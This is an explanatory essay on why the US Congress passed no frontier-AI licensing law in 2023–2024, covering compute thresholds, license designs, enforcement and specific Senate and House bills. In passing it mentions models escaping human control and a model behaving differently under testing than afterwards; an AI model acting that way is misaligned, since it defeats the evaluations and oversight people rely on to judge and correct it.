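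The clearest references came from Europe. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, reposted the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. But he was already interested. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). His government also had a light-touch, "pro-innovation" policy, as Hayward (2023) observed in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* the day after the statement appeared.

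That October, Sunak repeated the sentence almost word for word in a speech announcing an AI safety institute, which would test new models but have no power to keep them off the market. *Sunak says AI safety must be 'global priority'* reports that he also said people did not need to lose sleep over the risk "right now". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted the statement in September when she proposed a global panel on AI modeled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). The statement did not prompt the European Union's AI Act, which had been in the works since 2021.

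### What the public thought

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,407 US adults on June 2 and 3 and estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Many of those who disagreed thought other problems were more pressing, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

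These numbers can't show whether the statement changed anyone's mind, because the organization had not asked about it before it existed. A better comparison is a question that Rethink Priorities had also put to 2,444 adults in April, about how much they worried about AI's effects on their daily lives:

| Answer | April 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all worried | 27% | 24% |
| Worried a fair amount | 21% | 24% |

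About 52% of the time, a random American in June would be more worried than one in the other month, where 50% would mean no difference. The true change could have been zero. In June, 68% still worried only a little or not at all.

Other polls using the statement's exact words gave very different results. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of US voters agreed with it, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. The groups differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

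Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support particular policies, although its April poll had found support for regulation and even for a pause on some AI research. Senators probably cared more that few voters were worried enough about extinction to punish them for doing nothing, even though most would agree that it was worth preventing.

### No statute followed

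None of this led to a federal licensing or safety-testing law. Krueger, who had started the effort, wrote in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) that he wished the world had listened in 2023. By then he was calling for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, so a licensing law would not have satisfied him.

Later statements were more specific. The Center for AI Safety has said that its 2023 statement tried to establish a consensus, and that a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute also called for action. More than 134,000 people signed the 2025 statement, which asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, staff at several leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development,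 though they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

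## How would a license for AI models have worked, and was it a sound idea?

The main plan in Congress for licensing AI models fit on one page. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced it on September 8, 2023, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) contains the text, which has one paragraph on the license and four more on liability, exports, transparency and consumer protection.

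*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had gone into much more detail that July, describing when a license might make sense, what it could require and what might go wrong. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they disagreed on some points. The drafters of a bill could have started from either text, but would have had to settle a good deal that both left open.

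### What would trigger the requirement?

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to require a license for companies that develop models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, or "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models". Their example of the second kind was GPT-4, which was already on the market, and Altman had not asked for a license that covered existing products. They didn't explain what makes a model sophisticated, so a startup with a model half as good as GPT-4 could not have known whether it needed a license.

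Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham chose a trigger that is easier to apply. Their 2023 bill would have required dominant online platforms, including generative AI platforms, to get a license, and it measured dominance by monthly users and annual sales. But a small company can have a powerful model. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

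Anderljung and colleagues wanted to cover models that could seriously threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon. This definition is closer to what people feared, but a developer has to know before training whether it needs permission, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. So they considered a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure Biden later used in his executive order. They liked its simplicity and noted that a company able to buy that much computing can probably afford to comply with the rules, but they made no definite recommendation.

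A simple hand calculation shows which models such a threshold covers. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) breaks the 6 down into about two operations per parameter to run a token through the model and about four to work backward and correct the parameters.

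Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25

This is 10% below the threshold, so the company doesn't need a license. It would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. If it trained the model on 17 trillion, it would need a license, though users probably couldn't tell that model from the first one.

An efficient design makes a much bigger difference. In a "mixture of experts", each token passes through only a small part of the model, so *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, counts only the active parameters when estimating compute. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, according to *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026). The last row of this table shows the compute needed to train a model with those parameter counts on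 the same 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | License at 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| More data | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Efficient design | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | No |

The efficient model uses about 3% of the threshold. Its developer need not be dodging the law, because the same design also saves money.

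A developer can also stay under the threshold by enlarging a smaller model it has already trained instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, assume that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and suggest a lower threshold of 5 × 10^25 for models made this way. Under that threshold, the model in the table's first row would need a license if its developer had built it by enlarging another model.

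A developer can also use more computing power when the model is run, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that this could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it, although many of the techniques stop helping after a point. One possible fix is a second threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models that have had the extra training needed to benefit from these techniques. This could cover the efficient model in the table, but it could also cover Qwen3-8B, which *UberWeb* puts at 1.7 × 10^24 operations and which is small enough to run on a good laptop.

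Even a threshold of 10^26 would not stay selective for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projects 10 notable models above it by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator with 200 applications would want to raise the threshold to reduce its workload. But better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing, so models below a fixed threshold could become more dangerous, which is why Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it over time.

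Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, concludes that training thresholds are still useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but aren't enough to regulate AI on their own. That seems right, because an agency can use a threshold to choose which projects to examine, but it is a poor basis for deciding that the rest are safe.

### Permission to train or permission to release?

A license to train lets a regulator stop a project before the company has spent most of the money, but the regulator has to judge a model that hasn't been built yet. A license to release comes later, when the regulator can test the model but someone could also steal it.

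Blumenthal and Hawley did not say which kind of license they wanted. They called for testing before deployment, which suggests a license to release a model, but they wrote about licensing companies rather than models. It is unclear whether a licensed company would have had to apply again for its next model.

Anderljung and colleagues favored requiring a license for wide release if the risks became severe enough, and possibly one for development too. They considered a development license because a model could be stolen, or a company could use it internally and never sell it. Such a license might require good security and a risk assessment before each training run. The United States already regulates some research this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and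 accept inspections.

The most detailed procedure comes from Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, and borrows from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft:

- Before training, a company planning a model above a compute threshold submits a description, a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities will develop, and its security measures. It can't start until the regulator authorizes training.
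- During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
- After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator sets out how the company may release it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual version. Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs. Later they would also submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. The last step might be to require approval before a run. Companies already assess risks before spending so much, so the proposal treats sharing that work with the government as a small extra burden, though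 waiting for permission could be a much larger one.

### What would the applicant have to show?

Under the senators' framework, a new independent body would issue the licenses. It could audit companies that applied, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. Developers would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

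The senators' outline would have required companies to "maintain" a testing program, but not to pass the tests. A company could have run careful tests, found something alarming and still met every condition listed. This was weaker than what Altman and Amodei had requested, since both wanted a model to meet standards before its release. A full bill could have required models to pass, but its drafters would have had to write the standards or name someone who could.

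Anderljung and colleagues left the choice of agency to others and concentrated on the evidence. Developers would test for dangerous abilities and for how reliably they could control the model, and outside experts would check the work. The findings would then determine what happened to the model:

- If severe harm is extremely unlikely, the developer can release it without extra restrictions.
- If the tests find no severe risk but leave real doubt, the developer releases it with careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months.
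- If it has dangerous uses as well as safe ones, the developer adds safeguards, such as checking customers' identities.
- If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer does not release it and considers deleting it.

The paper's example of the last kind is an assistant that could design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic as bad as COVID and order its manufacture. Everyone can agree about that model, but the paper does not specify how much risk would put a less obvious model in the same category, or how confident the regulator would have to be.

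Updates cause another problem, because developers change their models constantly. Guha and colleagues ask when a change is large enough to require a new license. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests a lighter risk assessment about every three months and another before a "large" update, but leaves "large" undefined. The FDA has explored letting makers of AI medical devices describe some future changes in their first application, so that one approval covers them. Describing changes in advance is easier for a device that reads X-rays than for a chatbot that people use for many different tasks.

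### What happens after a violation, or a download?

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted the oversight body to enforce the law, perhaps alongside state attorneys general, and people to be able to sue over harms. They did not mention revoking a license, and set no penalty for training a model without one. Anderljung and colleagues listed fines, public announcements of violations and revoking a license. They also thought developers should be able to withdraw a released model quickly.

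A developer can withdraw a model only if it runs on computers the developer controls. Once people have downloaded a copy, the government can cancel the developer's license but can't recover the model. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

The senators' page has nothing on openly released models. *Frontier AI Regulation* calls open release an important public good but argues that developers may need to hold back potentially dangerous models until they can show that release is safe. It also points out a loophole in which someone downloads a model that is below the threshold and keeps training it until the total exceeds the threshold. One possible solution it gives is to put some minimal requirements on openly releasing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. If the threshold were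 10^26, a hundredth would be 10^24, which would include models that smaller developers can afford to train. OpenAI might also have had to comply, since it later released an open model, gpt-oss-120b.

### The case for acting first

The best argument for licensing comes from 1937, when the drug company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid version of a common medicine. The company had checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people before officials could collect the rest. As Salvador recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

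The threat of lawsuits, Hawley's preferred remedy in May, has a limit because a company can't lose more than it has. Damage of either one trillion or ten trillion dollars would bankrupt most AI developers, so the threat gives them no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The case for acting before harm occurs is therefore stronger when the possible harm is greater.

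A license also shifts the burden of proof from the government to the developer, which knows far more about its model. Without a license, officials have to discover the danger themselves and then justify intervening. Licensing requires the developer to produce evidence of safety before it can put the model on the market, which gives it a reason to pay for safety research that it might otherwise skip.

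Salvador credits the FAA's system with remarkable success, noting that only two people died in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the report's publication in August 2024, with over ten million flights a year. Certification is only part of the reason, since pilots and air traffic controllers matter too, and engineers had learned from decades of crashes what to test for. Still, the aircraft industry survived having to prove that its products were safe.

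The case for a license depends on a serious danger that the license can reduce. Guha and colleagues doubted that chatbots added much to what a would-be terrorist could already find. They showed that Wikipedia offered pointers much like those in a widely reported study of chatbots and pandemics, and suggested that controlling laboratories and their suppliers might work better. Their comparison is fair for ChatGPT as it was then, but it doesn't show what later models can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepts the same principle, that a regulator should count only the risk a model adds. Licensing would include measuring that added risk for each new model.

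### A moat for the big companies?

Days after Altman testified, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity accused him of seeking protection from competitors. In *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, the group argues that OpenAI could afford a license because it already had billions of dollars in backing, while a startup might stay small to avoid the cost.

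Drug regulation and health care licensing suggest that the worry about licenses favoring established firms is reasonable. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, though only part of that goes toward satisfying regulators. They describe the drug industry as notorious for limited competition. They also cite research linking lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state will require licenses in health care.

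Open-source developers have more to lose from licensing than most. Many have no revenue to pay for audits, and they can't monitor what people do with their models after downloading them. The public could lose too, because outsiders find flaws in open models that the developer has missed, and if thousands of apps depend on one company's model, they all share its weaknesses.

Supporters of licensing reply that it would apply only to the most capable models. These already cost over $100 million to train in 2024, according to Salvador, and a company that can afford that can also afford to apply for a license. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies for smaller developers and clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous.

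This is a good reply for a threshold of 10^26, but it gets weaker with each of the fixes described above. A regulator who lowers the threshold to catch efficient models, or to stop people from building on open ones, also brings in smaller developers. It would therefore be difficult to write a licensing law that is both gentle on newcomers and hard to evade.

Capture is also a danger after the law has passed. The agency would need experts, most of whom would work for the companies or hope to. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends independent advice, cooling-off periods before officials take industry jobs, and moving staff between roles. These measures would help somewhat. Capture isn't unique to licensing, since companies can also influence auditors and the people who write reporting rules, but companies have more to gain from influencing an agency that can keep a competitor's product off the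 market.

Americans for Prosperity also complained that licensing AI was a "backhanded attempt to license speech". It asked whether the government would give a license to GIPPR, a conservative chatbot. Mark and Scher (2025), who support approval rules, write in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They expect a licensing law with proper procedures to survive even if courts protect models more broadly. The question is still open because the Supreme Court has never ruled on a similar dispute from the 1990s over licenses for encryption software.

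Even a constitutional licensing law can tempt officials to punish a company they dislike. The best protection would be a short list of grounds for refusing a license, such as a model helping with weapons or escaping human control, that excludes a chatbot's opinions. Neither the senators nor the scholars wrote such a list.

### Could anyone enforce it?

In June 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would simply train models without a license. To catch them, the government would have to monitor data centers, including smaller and smaller ones as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023,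 had cost less than $1 million to train.

Falcon is weaker evidence than it seems, because training it took roughly 400 times less computation than the threshold. It had 40 billion parameters and was trained on about one trillion tokens, which required about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. A criminal could perhaps have afforded to train a model like Falcon in 2023, but could not have secretly trained one well beyond GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor said that a license for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would gain "at most" a few years.

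Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability by a few years might be worthwhile. *Frontier AI Regulation* found that other developers commonly matched new results within one or two years. If a license kept the ability out of general use for that long, software companies could fix the weaknesses it exploits and health officials could prepare for new pathogens. But the delay would help only if they did so, and neither text required anyone to.

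Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that licensing would concentrate the industry. This is somewhat in tension with the claim that nobody can enforce a license requirement, since a law that everyone ignores can't keep out competitors. Both can be true if honest startups would obey the law while criminals ignored it. But in 2023 the companies able to train frontier models were large, well known, and had a lot to lose by breaking the law.

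Developers abroad are harder to regulate. PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* reports that William Dally of Nvidia told the senators they could "regulate deployment and use but cannot regulate creation", since a model fits on a USB drive and people can train one anywhere. Anderljung and colleagues' partial answer was to apply the rules to any model offered to Americans, wherever its developer is. That works for a company that wants American customers but does little about a foreign model that people can download for free.

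Regulating use instead of training doesn't remove this difficulty. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models as they run, and found that the basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. People can also remove an open model's built-in safeguards by retraining it.

### Would the agency know what to look for?

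The government has some experience licensing AI. Guha and colleagues note that the FDA had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, the first in 1995. But each device has a particular job, and the agency can check how well the device does it. Researchers call general-purpose models "taskless" because they have no particular job. Crash tests work because engineers know roughly how cars crash, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model with millions of uses might fail.

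Money could solve part of the expertise problem. With perhaps ten applicants a year, Congress could afford to hire good people, and could charge the companies for it as it does with drug makers. Reviewing applications quickly enough would be harder. The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was down to 10.1 months, but researchers thought the agency might have saved time by relying on less evidence. Several newer models could appear while an AI company waited ten months. Mark and Scher expect licensing to survive in court, but they see slow agency rulemaking as its largest obstacle.

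Even a fast agency with excellent staff would lack a test that shows a model is safe. Testers who get a model to design a weapon learn that it is dangerous, but if they fail, the model may be harmless or they may have asked in the wrong way. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that users keep finding abilities that developers missed, that new tools can make an old model more capable, and that a model may behave differently in a test than it does afterwards.

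Carpenter and Ezell (2024) also argue, in *An FDA for AI?*, that drug regulation is hard to copy for AI because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can put sensible probabilities on them. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, but no trial can measure how often a new model leads to a catastrophe that has never happened.

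The strongest objection to licensing is that no frontier model can be proven safe, so a law that required proof would amount to a ban. If the law instead accepted that testers found nothing wrong, the government would be approving models it doesn't understand, and the public might trust them more than it should.

A middle course is to require things that inspectors can check. They can find out whether a company protects its model from theft, whether independent experts ran an agreed set of tests, and whether the company can shut the model down. These checks wouldn't prove that a model is safe, but they would catch a careless developer, and a regulator could add better tests as researchers develop them.

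The usual alternatives to a license need standards too. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief related to the Guha article, recommends outside audits with government oversight and reports of harmful incidents, because these would inform the government about risks without requiring a huge increase in its capacity. But auditors have to know what to measure, and the risk of a catastrophe is much harder to measure than bias in hiring. Even with hiring bias, New York City twice delayed enforcing its audit requirement for AI hiring tools, partly because so many people asked what the audits had to include.

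### How far did the idea fail on its merits?

A license to train any model above 10^26 operations would have been the easiest kind to write into law, but later technical changes have undermined it more than any other kind. With more efficient designs and heavier computing during use, the amount of computing used in training has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Congress could have let an agency adjust the threshold, but the agency's slow procedures would have made it hard to keep up.

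A license to release, limited to the few leading companies, was a better idea. Those companies could afford it and could not easily evade it. Its main weakness, as its supporters knew, was the lack of a safety test. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the AI systems of 2023 might create excessive burdens, and wanted governments to invest in standards and expertise before imposing it. A year later, Salvador made better evaluation an urgent recommendation. Congress therefore had a respectable reason not to pass a full licensing law in the fall of 2023, since the new agency would have had no test for deciding which models were safe to release.

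The same reason doesn't justify doing nothing. A law could have made companies report large training runs, secure their models against theft and let outsiders test them, while an agency learned enough to decide whether a license was worth having. Blumenthal and Hawley later moved in this direction. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and would have the Department of Energy gather data to guide future rules.

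Many critics of licensing also wanted some regulation. Guha and colleagues favored incident reports and audits, and they set aside the question of what Congress could pass. The critics' objections are good reasons to prefer a different law, but they can't explain why Congress didn't pass any law.

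## What did Congress do with the proposals?

Congress gave AI a great deal of attention between 2023 and 2025, but neither chamber voted on a bill requiring companies to test frontier models before release. Senators introduced three bills that came close to what the executives had asked for, but only the one least related to frontier models got out of committee.

### The closed-door forums

On September 13, 2023, the day after Brad Smith told a Senate panel that Microsoft supported licensing, Chuck Schumer brought more than 20 technology executives and civil society leaders to a private meeting with senators. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) reported that more than 60 senators attended. The meeting was the first of nine AI Insight Forums, which Schumer hosted with fellow Democrat Martin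 Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

When Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, everyone in the room raised a hand. He took this to mean that Congress had to act. But Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) reported that the guests disagreed about a new federal agency, which Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed five days earlier. Schumer's question was too broad to reveal these differences. The heads of Google and Microsoft could both answer yes, even though their companies had opposite views on a new agency.

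The forum's closed format made further progress hard. Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023) reported that the public couldn't watch and senators couldn't question the executives directly. Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley objected to the closed doors. In May, by contrast, Lindsey Graham had got Altman to endorse a license and an agency in public questioning.

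The other eight forums covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses of AI, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, AI risks, and national security. In total, more than 150 experts took part in the nine forums. Max Tegmark, who had organized the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both attended the innovation forum.

Schumer said the forums should "supplement, not supplant" the work of the committees. The committees could still write bills in the meantime, and some of their members did. So the forums don't explain why no licensing bill appeared that fall, although they took up time senators could have spent on one.

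Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) pointed out in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* that, by January 2024, the only national action on AI regulation had come from the executive branch. Nicol Turner Lee had taken part in the seventh forum. Most of the bills they listed as waiting in Congress covered narrower issues, such as labels on AI-generated content, disclaimers on political advertisements and unauthorized digital copies of performers. They advised Congress to start with incremental laws on what consumers cared about most.

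### A bill that let companies certify themselves

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced their AI accountability bill on November 15, 2023, while the forums were still going on. Two more senators from each party joined them. According to MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High-Impact AI*, they had considered licensing but preferred to let companies certify their own compliance, which they thought would cause fewer bottlenecks in the government and allow more innovation. Self-certification was a weaker requirement than the license that Blumenthal and Hawley, who sat on a different committee, had proposed two months earlier.

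Senator John Thune told the Senate that the country should regulate AI with the same "light touch" it had used for the internet (Senator John Thune's office, 2023). He still wanted a statute. He thought Biden's new executive order was too heavy-handed and warned that a new administration might well reverse it, as Trump did 14 months later.

The bill sorted AI systems by their use, as IBM had recommended. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023) contains the original text, which had three main levels of duty:

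- Notice. Large websites and apps would have to tell users when they were showing them AI-generated content.
- Reports. Some systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies using them would send the Commerce Department a report on their design and safety before deployment and every year afterwards.
- Certification. Other systems help run critical infrastructure, identify people from biometric data without their consent, or make decisions in criminal justice. Companies using these would assess the risks at least 30 days before release, and certify that the systems met standards written by the Commerce Department.

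The department could not keep a system off the market because of the risks described in a company's assessment. The company had 90 days after finishing the assessment to submit its report, so a system could have been in use for two months before officials learned about its risks. The department could ban a company from deploying a system only if the company had intentionally broken the law, though the attorney general could ask a court to stop violations of the certification rules.

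A frontier model would not have needed certification just because it was powerful. If an electricity company used GPT-4 to run its grid, the company would have had to certify the system, and OpenAI would have had to tell the company about the model's known risks and limitations. If OpenAI offered the same model to the public as a chatbot, it would mainly have had to tell users that they were reading AI-generated text.

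The bill also applied its stricter rules only to systems that posed a "significant risk", which it defined as severe, long-lasting and highly probable. That definition fits a hiring tool that regularly rejects qualified people, but it would leave out a small chance of catastrophe, which is what worried many signers of the extinction statement.

### The Senate's roadmap

In May 2024 the four hosts of the forums published their conclusions in the Senate AI Working Group's 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its introduction mentioned "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" as one reason for the group's work. The roadmap recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, a figure from an earlier national commission.

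The recommendations on spending named research programs to fund and bills to pass, including the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data. The section on AI risks named no bills and proposed neither a license nor a new agency.

That section encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed to meet "industry standards". Compliance would have been voluntary, and the industry would have set the standards. After holding nine forums, the senators also asked committees to develop a way of deciding whether and when the law should require testing before release. Altman and Amodei had told Congress a year earlier that it should require such tests for advanced models.

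The roadmap handled artificial general intelligence (AGI) in much the same way. It noted that people disagreed about what AGI was and how to tell when someone had built it. It said committees should define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. That order was sensible, and Altman's own proposal had suffered from the lack of a definition, but the group set no date for any of these steps.

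A few passages were bolder, and a committee could have based a strict law on them. The senators wanted committees to consider when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, perhaps as it classifies information about nuclear weapons. Like Altman, they preferred rules based on what a model can do, and they suggested using substitute measures until better tests existed.

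Few people read the document that way. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* said it contained "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". Schumer hoped committees would use it as a foundation, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). In September 2026, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, an Associated Press report, found that there had been "little follow up".

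### House Republicans ruled out a license

House Republicans thought even the roadmap went too far. Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Fox News in June 2024 that there was no consensus on AI legislation and that the Senate's approach would impede the industry and help China. He opposed adding regulations "to solve a problem that doesn't exist" but was willing to look at gaps in existing law.

Scalise had just met the Republicans on the House AI task force. Someone at the meeting told Fox News it seemed clear that Republican lawmakers would not support new agencies or licensing requirements for AI. Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired the task force, confirmed on the record that Scalise had made clear his position on both. Another member, French Hill of Arkansas, said it was premature to adopt broad rules like the European Union's, and that Congress should look at one sector at a time.

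This is the clearest point at which a licensing law became impossible in that Congress. As majority leader, Scalise helped decide which bills reached the House floor, so a licensing bill would probably have failed there even if 60 senators had backed it. But no such bill existed. Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, six months before Scalise spoke. Senators may have expected the House to object, but House opposition doesn't explain why Blumenthal and Hawley hadn't at least introduced their plan.

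Obernolte had a short list of what he called easy, basic bills that he thought the House could still pass in 2024. Narrow bills were easier for the parties' leaders to agree on, but less likely to deal with what a frontier model might do.

### One senator's amendment

The Senate Commerce Committee rescheduled the markup of its AI bills several times. On July 31, 2024, it amended and approved the Thune-Klobuchar bill. It also approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, by Todd Young and the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. This bill would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law. The institute was part of NIST, which could not make or enforce rules.

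Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, saw such bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. He proposed replacing the entire Young-Cantwell bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order, the White House's nonbinding "AI Bill of Rights" and anything similar. That December, Axios reported that no other senator supported his amendment.

Losing that vote did not matter much. The bills' supporters hoped to attach them to legislation that Congress had to pass before the end of the year, but a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, blocked the attempt. Young complained that nobody had raised a substantive objection to his bill, and he offered to change its name or text to satisfy the critics. A bill on auditing AI systems, which had also cleared the committee, stalled too.

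These bills avoided most of the objections to licensing. The Young-Cantwell bill had support from both parties and from industry, and it did not give anyone the power to block a model. Congress still did not pass it, so the faults of licensing can't be the whole reason Congress passed no safety law.

Schumer said that he and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had agreed to finish some AI legislation by the end of 2024, but that Senate Republicans backed out after the November elections. This is Schumer's account, but Republicans did have a reason to wait, since they were about to take over the Senate and the White House.

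The Thune-Klobuchar bill went onto the Senate's calendar on December 18, four and a half months after the committee had approved it and about two weeks before it expired. The Senate held no vote on it, according to Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2023). Thune replaced Schumer as majority leader in January 2025, but no version of his bill has become law.

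### The House task force

The House task force published its report on December 17, 2024. The report has 253 pages, 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). Obernolte led the task force with Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had signed the extinction statement.

The report recommended that Congress regulate AI step by step and sector by sector, with existing agencies responsible for their own fields. At the press conference, members contrasted this approach with universal bureaucracies and licensing regimes, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024). Obernolte said it would be "foolish to assume" that Congress knew enough to finish the job with one big bill. He wanted to divide the work into "bite-sized pieces".

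His caution was reasonable while nobody had a reliable safety test for frontier models. But regulating by sector has the same weakness as IBM's plan. An agency that oversees banks or medical devices would not normally check whether a general-purpose model helps people make a biological weapon.

Obernolte also said that investors feared what regulation might do, and he hoped an agreement between the parties would reassure them. Altman and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the task force their views while it worked on the report.

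In June 2023 Lieu also joined a bipartisan proposal for a national commission to recommend AI rules. A year and a half later he presented a report that called for gradual regulation, which was consistent with both that proposal and the statement he had signed.

### A power to block a model

The strongest of the three bills came two days after the task force's report. It began as a framework that Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, sent to the Senate working group in the spring of 2024 with Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine. They wanted federal oversight of the development and release of models more advanced than any then available, and of the chips used to build them. They had not decided whether an agency or a coordinating body should provide it, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's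 office.

With Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, they turned the framework into the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with authority over models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or specialized in fields such as biology. The process had four steps:

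- The office would design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.
- A company that wanted to release a covered model would run the test and send the office its results.
- The office could then choose to review the model, and would have 90 days to finish.
- If it found that the company had not done enough to reduce one of these risks to national security, it could prohibit the release.

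The company could ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

This came close to what Altman had described in May 2023, but it was not quite a license, because a company would not have needed permission to release its model. Officials could have vetoed the release, but if they did nothing, a company that had run the test and reported the results could go ahead. The bill did not clearly require the company to wait for a review to finish, although the secretary of commerce could have set a timetable by regulation.

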